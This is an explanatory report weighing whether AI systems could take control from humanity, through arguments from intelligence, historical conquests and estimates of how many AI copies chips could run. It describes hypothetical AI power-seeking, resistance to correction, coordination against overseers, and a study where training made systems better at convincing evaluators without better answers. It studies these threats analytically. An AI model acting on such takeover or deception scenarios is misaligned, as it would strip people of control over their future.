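# Could AI Systems Take Control from Humanity? Numbers, Intelligence, Hacking and New Weapons

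## What the question asks and how the argument runs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, by force, deception or both. The worry dates back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a people who destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would replace them. Alan Turing cited the novel when he raised the possibility himself, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their systems, and California's Senate Bill 53 counts such a loss among the incidents they must report, according to *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Some experts regard the whole idea as implausible and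 others think human extinction is a plausible result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this disagreement without resolving it.

In this report, a model is a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts, by training on text and other data, until the model produces useful output. It reads and writes tokens, which are units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. The owner of a trained model can run many instances of it at once, and each running instance is called a copy. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions.

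In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. These abilities affect how to read even quite recent assessments. In February 2026, for example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress.

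### Whether AI would try and whether it could succeed

Discussions of takeover often run two questions together: whether AI systems would try to take control, and whether they would succeed if they did. Writing the risk as a product keeps them apart:

P(takeover) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(S | C, T)

C means that AI systems capable of a serious attempt exist, T that some of them make one, and S that it succeeds. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is a probability that assumes the earlier events have happened. If all three factors were 50 per cent, the risk would be 12.5 per cent. If the last were 1 per cent instead, the risk would be 0.25 per cent, and even if capable systems were certain to make an attempt, it would be only 0.5 per cent.

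This report is about that last factor, which writers on AI risk often take for granted. The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), for instance, starts by assuming that an AI system with the wrong aims is able to dominate humanity, and then asks what would follow.

The last factor depends a good deal on how strictly C is defined. If "capable enough" means capable of defeating everyone, success follows by definition and the interesting question moves to the first factor. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deliberately set a lower bar. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately how gaining power would affect those plans. He accepted that some systems of this kind might pose little threat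 even in combination, and doubted that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the years to 2070. The first two are that it becomes feasible to build such systems and that there are strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Multiplying his guesses at the six probabilities gave about 5 per cent, which he later raised to over 10 per cent. The fifth premise covers almost all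 of the "could" question. Carlsmith did not take it for granted, since a trillion dollars of damage is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas and falls far short of defeating humanity.

One weakness of the product is that T and S are not independent, because a system that forecasts the results of its actions well has less reason to make an attempt that would fail. Evidence about what AI could do therefore bears on what it would do, and the absence of serious attempts so far is weak evidence about how systems with better prospects would behave. Carlsmith also warns that people who multiply many guesses tend to treat the steps as more separate than they are, and can lower the answer simply by adding steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and reject any single multiplication for all AI risk, since human misuse, careless organisations and runaway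 competition work through different causes. They have a point, but it limits the formula's scope more than its use. The formula covers only deliberate attempts by AI systems, so it leaves out a gradual process in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back.

An AI system can "try" to do something, as the word is used here, without being conscious or feeling hatred. By Carlsmith's test, a system plans in the relevant sense if we can predict what it will do by assuming it chooses actions for their expected results. The Go-playing program AlphaGo passes this test, at least within its game, but a thermostat does not.

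An AI system might attempt this if it had aims that its developers and users did not intend, which is called being misaligned. Developers cannot write aims directly into a model; they reward behaviour and hope that the right aims result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any long-term aim, a capable misaligned system could have reason to acquire them and to resist correction. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this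 case at length. It also reports the reply of Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that training rewards performance on assigned tasks, which secret plots do not improve. The experiments do not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating grades the evidence and is not a probability, and many of the warning signs came from artificial settings.

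### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide how the world goes, whether or not they survive. Extinction means that every human dies. A lasting takeover disempowers people, but so can the slow slide just described. Extinction does not require a takeover, because a failed attempt could kill everyone and leave no working AI system in charge.

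Arguments about one of these outcomes often don't apply to the others. Proof that no weapon could reach every island, polar station and mountain valley would be a strong argument against extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly insist that an extinction argument must explain why scattered populations would all fail to survive and adapt. But such proof would not rule out a takeover, because AI systems that held the power grids, ports and armed forces would control humanity's future even if the islanders lived on undisturbed. Likewise, if AI systems would need human technicians for decades, that is a reason to doubt that they would kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would rule through payment and threats.

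Official documents mostly use another phrase, "loss of control", and they use it loosely. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues point out that the European code's definition does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. They reviewed scenarios from the literature and rated twelve of them by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. The results range from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, to a "strict" loss of control that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A finding about loss of control may therefore concern a model that disobeyed an instruction in a test, which is weak evidence about whether AI could defeat humanity.

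### From one superintelligence to many ordinary systems

The modern form of the argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom described how one such system might come to dominate the world through "superpowers" such as hacking, persuasion and inventing new technology. People who doubted that a machine could become so much smarter than humans, or that one machine could get so far ahead of all others, had a reason to dismiss the danger.

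Carlsmith dropped some of these assumptions. His argument does not require superintelligence, a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant system. Many AI systems could compete and bargain among themselves and still leave people with no say. He was also more careful than much of the earlier literature about what superior ability would achieve. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to the best organisations, especially if they have advanced technology and AI systems of their own. A hacking ability that looks formidable against the defences of 2021 would have to overcome the defences in place when it is used.

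A year later Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on his blog Cold Takes, which addresses only the "could" question. He asks the reader to assume that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems with human-like research and planning skills that coordinate to overthrow humanity. By defeat he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argues that this would not require superintelligence, because systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources. His calculation starts from several hundred million copies. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find such a threat alarming, whether or not it came from beings with bodies.

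Karnofsky also argues that anyone who accepts that AI could win should already worry about misaligned AI, even before hearing why it would attack. This doesn't follow from the formula, since a high chance of success adds almost no risk if an attempt is extremely unlikely. His argument is better read as one about the burden of proof. Very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", so he thinks people who propose to build another should have to show why it is safe.

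By 2025 80,000 Hours could set out three forms that the threat might take:

- one superintelligent system with extraordinary abilities, which is Bostrom's picture;
- an "army" of copies of a roughly human-level system, which is Karnofsky's;
- a range of different advanced systems that join forces against people, a possibility the article traces to work on collusion between AI systems.

An objection to one of these arguments can leave the others standing. If intelligence far above the human level brings little extra power, a single superintelligence seems less dangerous, but a vast number of ordinary copies is still as much of a threat. If the world's chips can run only a modest number of copies, that weakens the argument from numbers but not the one from superintelligence. 80,000 Hours uses hundreds of millions of AI workers as its example, but concedes in a note that this is fairly aggressive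 and that thousands or millions might be a more conservative starting point.

### What an attempt would need

All three forms need enough capability, though of different kinds. A single system has to make up in quality what it lacks in numbers. Copies can divide the work if each is reliable enough to be worth running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that AI systems would have to combine separate skills in sequence, over long periods, in real environments where people respond.

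AI systems would then have to turn their capability into power over weapons or critical systems, the ones on which society or its defence depends, such as electricity, water, finance, communications and military command. They could break in, or people may give them wide access because companies and armed forces gain from doing so. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats where a system is deployed as a separate condition, alongside what the system can do and what it is inclined to do. The same system is far more dangerous in a power company's control room than in customer service.

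The AI systems would also have to survive people's attempts to switch them off. Karnofsky concedes that depending on servers would make things harder for them, but does not think it would stop a large population of them. He describes his account of how they might become secure as speculative.

Finally, unless a single system can do everything alone, the systems have to act together. Copies of one model might do so easily if they share aims. Systems from rival companies would need some reason to side with one another against the people who run them. Karnofsky assumes they have one when he responds to the hope that competing AI systems would hold each other in check.

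## What human dominance over other animals shows

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests, farms and mines. Writers who worry about an AI takeover often start from this fact, because it suggests that a more intelligent species can gain control over a physically stronger one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines substantially more intelligent than they are. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book, Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage leading to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow".

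Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. If machines surpassed those brains, he argued, humanity's fate would depend on the machines. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called this the "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He is more explicit about how intelligence leads to control, writing that it allows humans to coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology.

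### The steps of the argument

Restricted to whether AI could take control, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans largely control what happens to gorillas, chimpanzees and other large animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A similar advantage in intelligence over humans would give its holder similar control over humans.
4. AI systems will come to have that advantage.

The conclusion is that AI systems will then be able to take control of humanity's future. Ngo's version adds two steps, that the systems would pursue large-scale aims of their own and that those aims would conflict with ours. He was less confident in these steps than in the claim that misaligned systems of this kind would gain control.

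Few people would dispute that humans control what happens to gorillas, and the forecast that AI will outthink humans needs its own evidence. The argument depends mostly on the inference from animals to people. It assumes that because one species once gained an advantage over animals with no complex language or advanced technology, AI could gain a comparable advantage over humans, who have both. In 2024, Carlsmith called the argument the most succinct one for AI risk and also "very far from airtight logic". *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes this remark and lists several objections.

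Intelligence doesn't generally go with dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it would be odd to say that elephants dominate moths. Intelligence seems to bring very little control over other species until we reach humans, who have a great deal. This looks more like a threshold than a steady slope. Perhaps a species that can talk, plan and improve its tools begins to accumulate technology, and a species just short of that does not. If so, humans have already crossed the threshold, and a being further above it might have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over gorillas. Or there might be other thresholds higher up. We can't tell which is true by looking at animals, since no species has gone further than ours.

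Another objection is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still control what happens to them. Russell is right that a species can lose control of its fate without being worse at everything, but his reply leaves open which abilities matter. A calculator does sums better than any human but, as AI Impacts notes, does not dominate anyone. The sensible candidates are the abilities Ngo mentions, coordination and technology, and researchers can directly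 investigate whether AI systems surpass people at those.

Researchers also dispute how large the original human advantage was. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards. If a small improvement in general reasoning produced the enormous gap in power between the two species, then machines slightly more intelligent than people might be vastly more powerful. Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She suggests that the small difference might have helped humans communicate, and that AI researchers have no particular reason to expect another jump of that kind just above the human level. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo doubts that the underlying methods of human thinking changed in any major way after the split from chimpanzees, because the two species' brains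 are so similar.

### Culture and cooperation

Grace's more fundamental objection is that individual intelligence did not make humans powerful. People share their modest discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, who has ordinary intelligence and lives in the United States today. Fetching water could cost Alice a whole day's effort, but Bob can order drinks made on other continents. Most of what Bob can use came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice and him. Bob can also coordinate with others far better, through banks, the internet and instant messages, whereas Alice had an occasional meeting of several tribes.

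*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is the standard statement of this view. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's naval expedition, which became stuck in the Arctic ice in the 1840s. Every man died, although Inuit families had lived in the region for centuries. Franklin's crews were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked the knowledge that the Inuit had built up over generations about how to hunt, dress and find shelter there.

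If Grace and Henrich are right, the usual comparison of one machine with one person is misleading. A machine with the intelligence of one human, and nothing else, would be about as powerful as Alice. Grace applies the same reasoning to weapons research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and it still needed a huge workforce after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. She says that anyone who expects a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person to produce even better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

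This is a good argument against a takeover by a single system only modestly better than the best humans. It is much weaker against a takeover by many copies, because a hundred thousand copies working together would be a kind of society. Grace accepts that AI systems with more combined ability than a large number of people could make great progress. Later versions of the argument from human dominance take her point into account. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) attributes human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities".

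Unlike Alice, AI systems start with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, because developers train them on an enormous body of human writing. A person needs about twenty years of upbringing and education to absorb a small part of that knowledge, and the next person has to begin again, whereas a company that has trained one model can start another copy that knows everything the first did. When the company improves the model, every new copy has the improvement. What a running copy learns on the job spreads less automatically, because somebody has to pass on its notes or use them in further training, but that is still quick compared with teaching a new generation of people. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo humans at extracting information from the common stock of knowledge and at coordinating.

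She sees two limits. Some human knowledge is in habits, personal instruction and physical things. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from the work of the engineers who designed it, even if they never wrote down everything they knew. This obstacle seems less serious than it did in 2022, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters in their subject, and laboratory and factory work may be different.

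The other limit is access, because what a person can do with society's knowledge depends on whether others employ, pay, trust or elect that person. Grace expects that AI systems may lack such standing, and that their owners will receive the money the systems earn. On this account, control over the future depends on how far people let AI systems into the institutions that hold human power, and higher measured intelligence would not by itself change that.

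### What gorillas could not do

People are building AI on purpose, whereas the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans "by pure chance", as a column in the Taipei Times (2024) puts it. Bostrom regarded this as humanity's one advantage, that "we get to make the first move". Developers can test a model, retrain it or decide not to release it, while gorillas had no such control over how humans evolved. The size of this advantage depends on how well developers can tell what aims a model has, which so far they can do only imperfectly. Developers are also selecting strongly for greater ability, and far faster than natural selection did.

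People can use AI too, so the relevant comparison, as Grace points out, is between an AI system and humans with the best available tools, including other AI. Gorillas never had human inventions to use in their dealings with us. AI systems also currently need people to supply their chips and electricity, whereas early humans did not need gorillas to survive.

Another difference is that humans never set out to defeat the gorillas. They cleared land, hunted and dug mines, and gorillas lost their habitat as a result. 80,000 Hours uses this to suggest that very capable AI systems might see little benefit in trading with people, just as humans do not negotiate with wild animals before destroying their habitats. That prospect is disturbing, but it resembles gradual displacement more than a deliberate attempt to seize control. The gorillas had no idea what was happening and could not organise against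 it, so their defeat is poor evidence about a contest with an opponent that can recognise a threat, discuss it and prepare. The comparison also does not show how machines would behave. The journalist Danny Fortson reports that when he suggested humans were the gorillas in Russell's scenario, Russell rejected the assumption that machines would treat us as we have treated other species.

Humans have failed to eliminate some species and diseases that harm them. Rats live in most large cities despite centuries of traps and poison, insects still eat crops, and smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. So superior intelligence isn't always enough to eliminate another species. This offers us limited reassurance, because humans have more in common with gorillas than with rats. We are large, we breed slowly and most of us depend on farms, ports and power stations that are easy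 to find. However, we can move, hide and plan in ways no gorilla can. The survival of rats is some reason to doubt that a more intelligent opponent could easily cause human extinction. It is hardly a reason to doubt that such an opponent could disempower us, since the rats in a city don't decide how people run it.

### When human groups conquered others

Comparisons between groups of humans remove some of these differences, because both sides can plan, negotiate and learn about the enemy. Grace uses the example of corporations, which pursue their own aims and do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet mostly remain under human control. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can object, resign or inform the police. Grace argues that the argument about AI must then rely on this difference, because an argument from superior ability alone would apply to corporations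 too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, looked instead at the European conquests of the early 1500s. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) challenges the idea that an AI system starting with few resources would need almost god-like technology to win. Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque all started out much weaker than the states they attacked. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked at first from encyclopedia articles. His figures, which are rough, are these:

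| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Afonso, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 men on landing, about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 soldiers on arrival | Usually about 1,000 soldiers |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people; 80,000–300,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Several richer and more populous states, some with more cannons |
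| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals, later puppet rulers | Allies gained from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox during the war | Severe, alongside a civil war | None that mattered |
| Result | Fall of the capital and the empire | Control of the empire after decades of revolts | Strategic ports |

In Mexico, a huge coalition of indigenous peoples defeated the Aztecs, and a small group of foreigners ended up in charge of it. By the final assault, Spaniards made up at most about one in 80 of the soldiers on their side, and the two armies may have been about the same size. It is therefore misleading to say that 500 men conquered an empire. The Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons to join the coalition. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* cited the historian Matthew Restall's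 *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to explain that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples, who looked for allies against one another and especially against the strongest local power. The Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed with these peoples.

Kokotajlo's account centers on military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a would-be ruler persuades people to obey, wins a battle, gains allies from the victory and uses them in the next one. Applied to AI, this suggests that two groups of humans could fight a war, the group with AI advisers could win, and the advisers could then turn out to be the real rulers. This is probably the most useful idea in the essay, and it does not depend on the exact numbers.

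The main disagreement is about disease. Matthew Barnett, who commented on the essay, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases explain the American conquests far better than technology or strategy. From reading Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he took this to be the consensus of historians. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor, his successor and most of the other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought each other for the throne. Barnett quotes estimates that it killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the population within a few years. In Mexico, it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. He adds that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late 19th century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

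Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. He has a point about numbers, since an Aztec empire that had lost nine people in ten would still have vastly outnumbered 500 Spaniards. But an epidemic that kills commanders does more damage than the loss of numbers alone. Afonso's success without an epidemic also supports Kokotajlo, but Afonso had more support from home and somewhat better ships and cannons, and he captured ports, not whole empires. Both complete conquests took place during epidemics, so the limit seems worth keeping.

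The role of luck is harder to assess. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and Kokotajlo says that Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times. Between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Kokotajlo denies picking convenient examples. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence, and he predicted a third before he looked for one and found Afonso. This suggests that the Europeans had some real advantage, but we can't infer from it how often an attempt with the same advantage would fail, because he was searching for people who had succeeded.

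Nobody in this debate thinks the conquistadors won because of greater intelligence. Kokotajlo credits experience combined with moderately better technology. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI system the kind of advantage that experience gave the conquistadors, but the conquests provide no test of this. He also claims that his conclusion is stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning at all. That would be true only if they won because of something AI systems could also have, such as better technology. If they won because of smallpox or luck, his conclusion is weaker.

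### Possibility and speed

The rise of humans shows that greater intelligence, together with the culture it makes possible, can lead to lasting dominance over physically stronger species. This is a single case, so it cannot show that greater intelligence must lead to dominance, least of all over opponents who understand what is happening. The conquests show that a group can come to rule a much larger population without first being stronger than everyone else combined, at least when that population is divided or in crisis.

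Neither comparison shows how long an AI takeover would take. The Aztec capital fell about two years after Cortés landed. In Peru the Spanish needed about forty years to secure their dominance, and in both places they ruled at first through local elites and existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The last indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Humans took far longer to gain control over other animals. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before they took up farming. They spent much of that time building up knowledge that AI systems now acquire in training, so there is no reason to expect the same delay from AI systems. But the animals could not study humans and change their defences in response, so this history doesn't show how much time opponents who can do so would add.

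## How many AI copies could run and what numbers are worth

The argument from numbers depends on how many AI copies could run at once, which depends on how much computation each copy needs and how much the world's chips can supply.

### Karnofsky's calculation

A company needs far more computation to train a large model than to run one copy of it. Once training ends, the same chips are free to run copies. Karnofsky built his estimate on this difference:

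copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who used the human brain, among other things, as a guide to how much computation human-level AI would need. In the footnotes to his Cold Takes essay he assumes that training such a system takes 10^30 operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The rest is division:

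1. 10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds of running time.
2. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years.
3. The chips that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for one year each.

The essay itself gives this as "several hundred million". Karnofsky takes the world's working-age population to be about 5 billion, so the copies would equal roughly 5 to 10 per cent of it. They would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. If each copy really equals a person, headcount understates their labour, because a copy that runs all year works about 8,760 hours, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

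Karnofsky makes clear that his inputs are guesses. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure instead would cut the number of copies to 30 million. He also assumes that training takes about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036, the year of his example. He says using her central estimates throughout would give even more copies, but at a later date.

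Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could research how to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to a population of billions.

### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

The result depends on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it, and developers have changed both amounts since Karnofsky wrote in 2022. Language models then mostly answered at once, but current models often write out a long chain of reasoning first. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that this longer reasoning accounts for most of the progress since late 2024, after growth in the computation used for the first stage of training had stalled.

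If a model needs a hundred times as many tokens to finish a job, the same chips can finish only about a hundredth as many jobs. Both Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* conclude that developers who rely on longer reasoning will be able to run fewer copies of each new model at once. Forethought's paper starts from a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies. That is already far below Karnofsky's figure, partly because 2024's training runs were much smaller than the one he imagined.

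This objection has limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply to Ord from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns and stops helping after a certain number of tokens. Developers also use long reasoning during training: they have a model work through problems, then train it on the results. Training then needs more computing power, so more chips are available to run copies afterwards.

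Karnofsky's assumption about running costs has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. At 35 tokens per second, that is between 3.5 and 21 trillion operations per second. Epoch assumes that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, so one copy would need hardware rated at roughly 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is within that range. The size of the training run is the less certain part of his calculation, but we can avoid relying on it by counting the chips that exist.

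### Counting from the chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. Blackwell was then the newest generation from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The estimate covers 3.4 million chips, which provided roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that was about as capable as GPT-5 had been in August 2025.

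The number of copies that could run depends heavily on how much text each one has to take into account. A model first reads the whole request, and how long this takes depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model and a stored record of the text so far from memory, so the speed of the memory limits how fast the model writes. Hundreds of users served together can share each fetch of the model, but each user has a separate record, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch calculated the speed of both stages, then corrected the results against 111 test runs on real hardware. For one rack of 72 chips handling short requests, the correction lowered the estimate from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

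Epoch assumed that users want at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing the total by 35 gives the number of streams, where a stream is one copy writing continuously at that speed. Epoch expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year. The last two columns use that growth rate.

| Text read per request | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Streams, end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
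|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.9 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 580 million | 2 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 49 million | 165 million |

A separate measurement supports the middle row. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds more until the hardware is too slow. The requests average about 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA reports that one GB300, the better of the two Blackwell types in Epoch's estimate, supported 57.5 agents running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens per second. Epoch's middle row implies about 50 streams per chip. The match is partly luck, since the models differ and NVIDIA tuned its system for the test, but it makes a tenfold error in either direction unlikely. NVIDIA's older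 H200 chip supported only 1.4 agents, so the 60 per cent of computing power that Epoch left out would add fewer copies than its size suggests.

The bottom row is in some ways the most relevant to a takeover, because a copy carrying out a long plan has to keep a lot of text in view. Long sessions with agents now dominate the use of commercial models, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. Epoch treated every request as new, with 128,000 tokens to read from the beginning. But agents mostly return to text they have already processed, and their chips can reuse the stored record. Such repeated text made up more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. So 14 million is probably too low for the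 end of 2025.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how fast the capacity to run AI agents is growing. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Across all AI chips sold to date, that capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, the 14 million streams would have become 66 million by the end of 2026, not 49 million. Much of the growth came from one new generation of chips, which had eight times the capacity per chip. Epoch expects the next generation to increase capacity about 2.2-fold, so growth should slow. When Epoch checked its method against a newer Kimi model, the chips delivered about half the calculated output.

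Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies therefore looks reasonable as an order of magnitude, though for a different reason from the one he gave. All the world's newest chips together could now run roughly that many, but no single company owns them all. The strongest models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips could run fewer copies of them.

### From streams to workers

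How much work a stream does depends on how much text a job takes. At 35 tokens per second, a stream produces about 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI suggests two ways of converting tokens into human working days. One uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, one stream does the work of nearly 13 people, because it is about four times as fast and runs 24 hours a day.

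The other conversion uses software tasks that researchers know how long people take to do. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. By this measure, a stream does the work of between 0.4 and 4 people. The two methods convert the 14 million streams in the bottom row of the table into anywhere from 5 million to 180 million workers. Epoch also got a wide range when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI alone could deploy in late 2025. Its central figure was 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

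All these figures cover only the tasks that AI systems can do. A good test of remote work is whether a client would accept the finished job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to AI agents by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

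An increase from one project in forty to two in five within about a year is very large, but the best agent still fails on most of the projects. Fable 5.2 reached its score at a high effort setting, which uses more tokens per project, so the same chips can handle fewer projects. In the same month, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met its standard for employees.

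Failure rates like these affect long plans more than single projects. If a plan needs three projects in a row and each succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. Extra copies could make up for this by trying again. Five independent attempts at one project would produce at least one success 93 per cent of the time, though this helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, because if one copy fails for lack of some skill, the other four will probably fail as well.

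### What more copies would add

In some kinds of work, output grows in proportion to the number of workers. Twice as many AI copies can answer twice as many customers, read twice as many documents or watch twice as many cameras. Much economic activity scales this way, as does much of what armies and police forces do.

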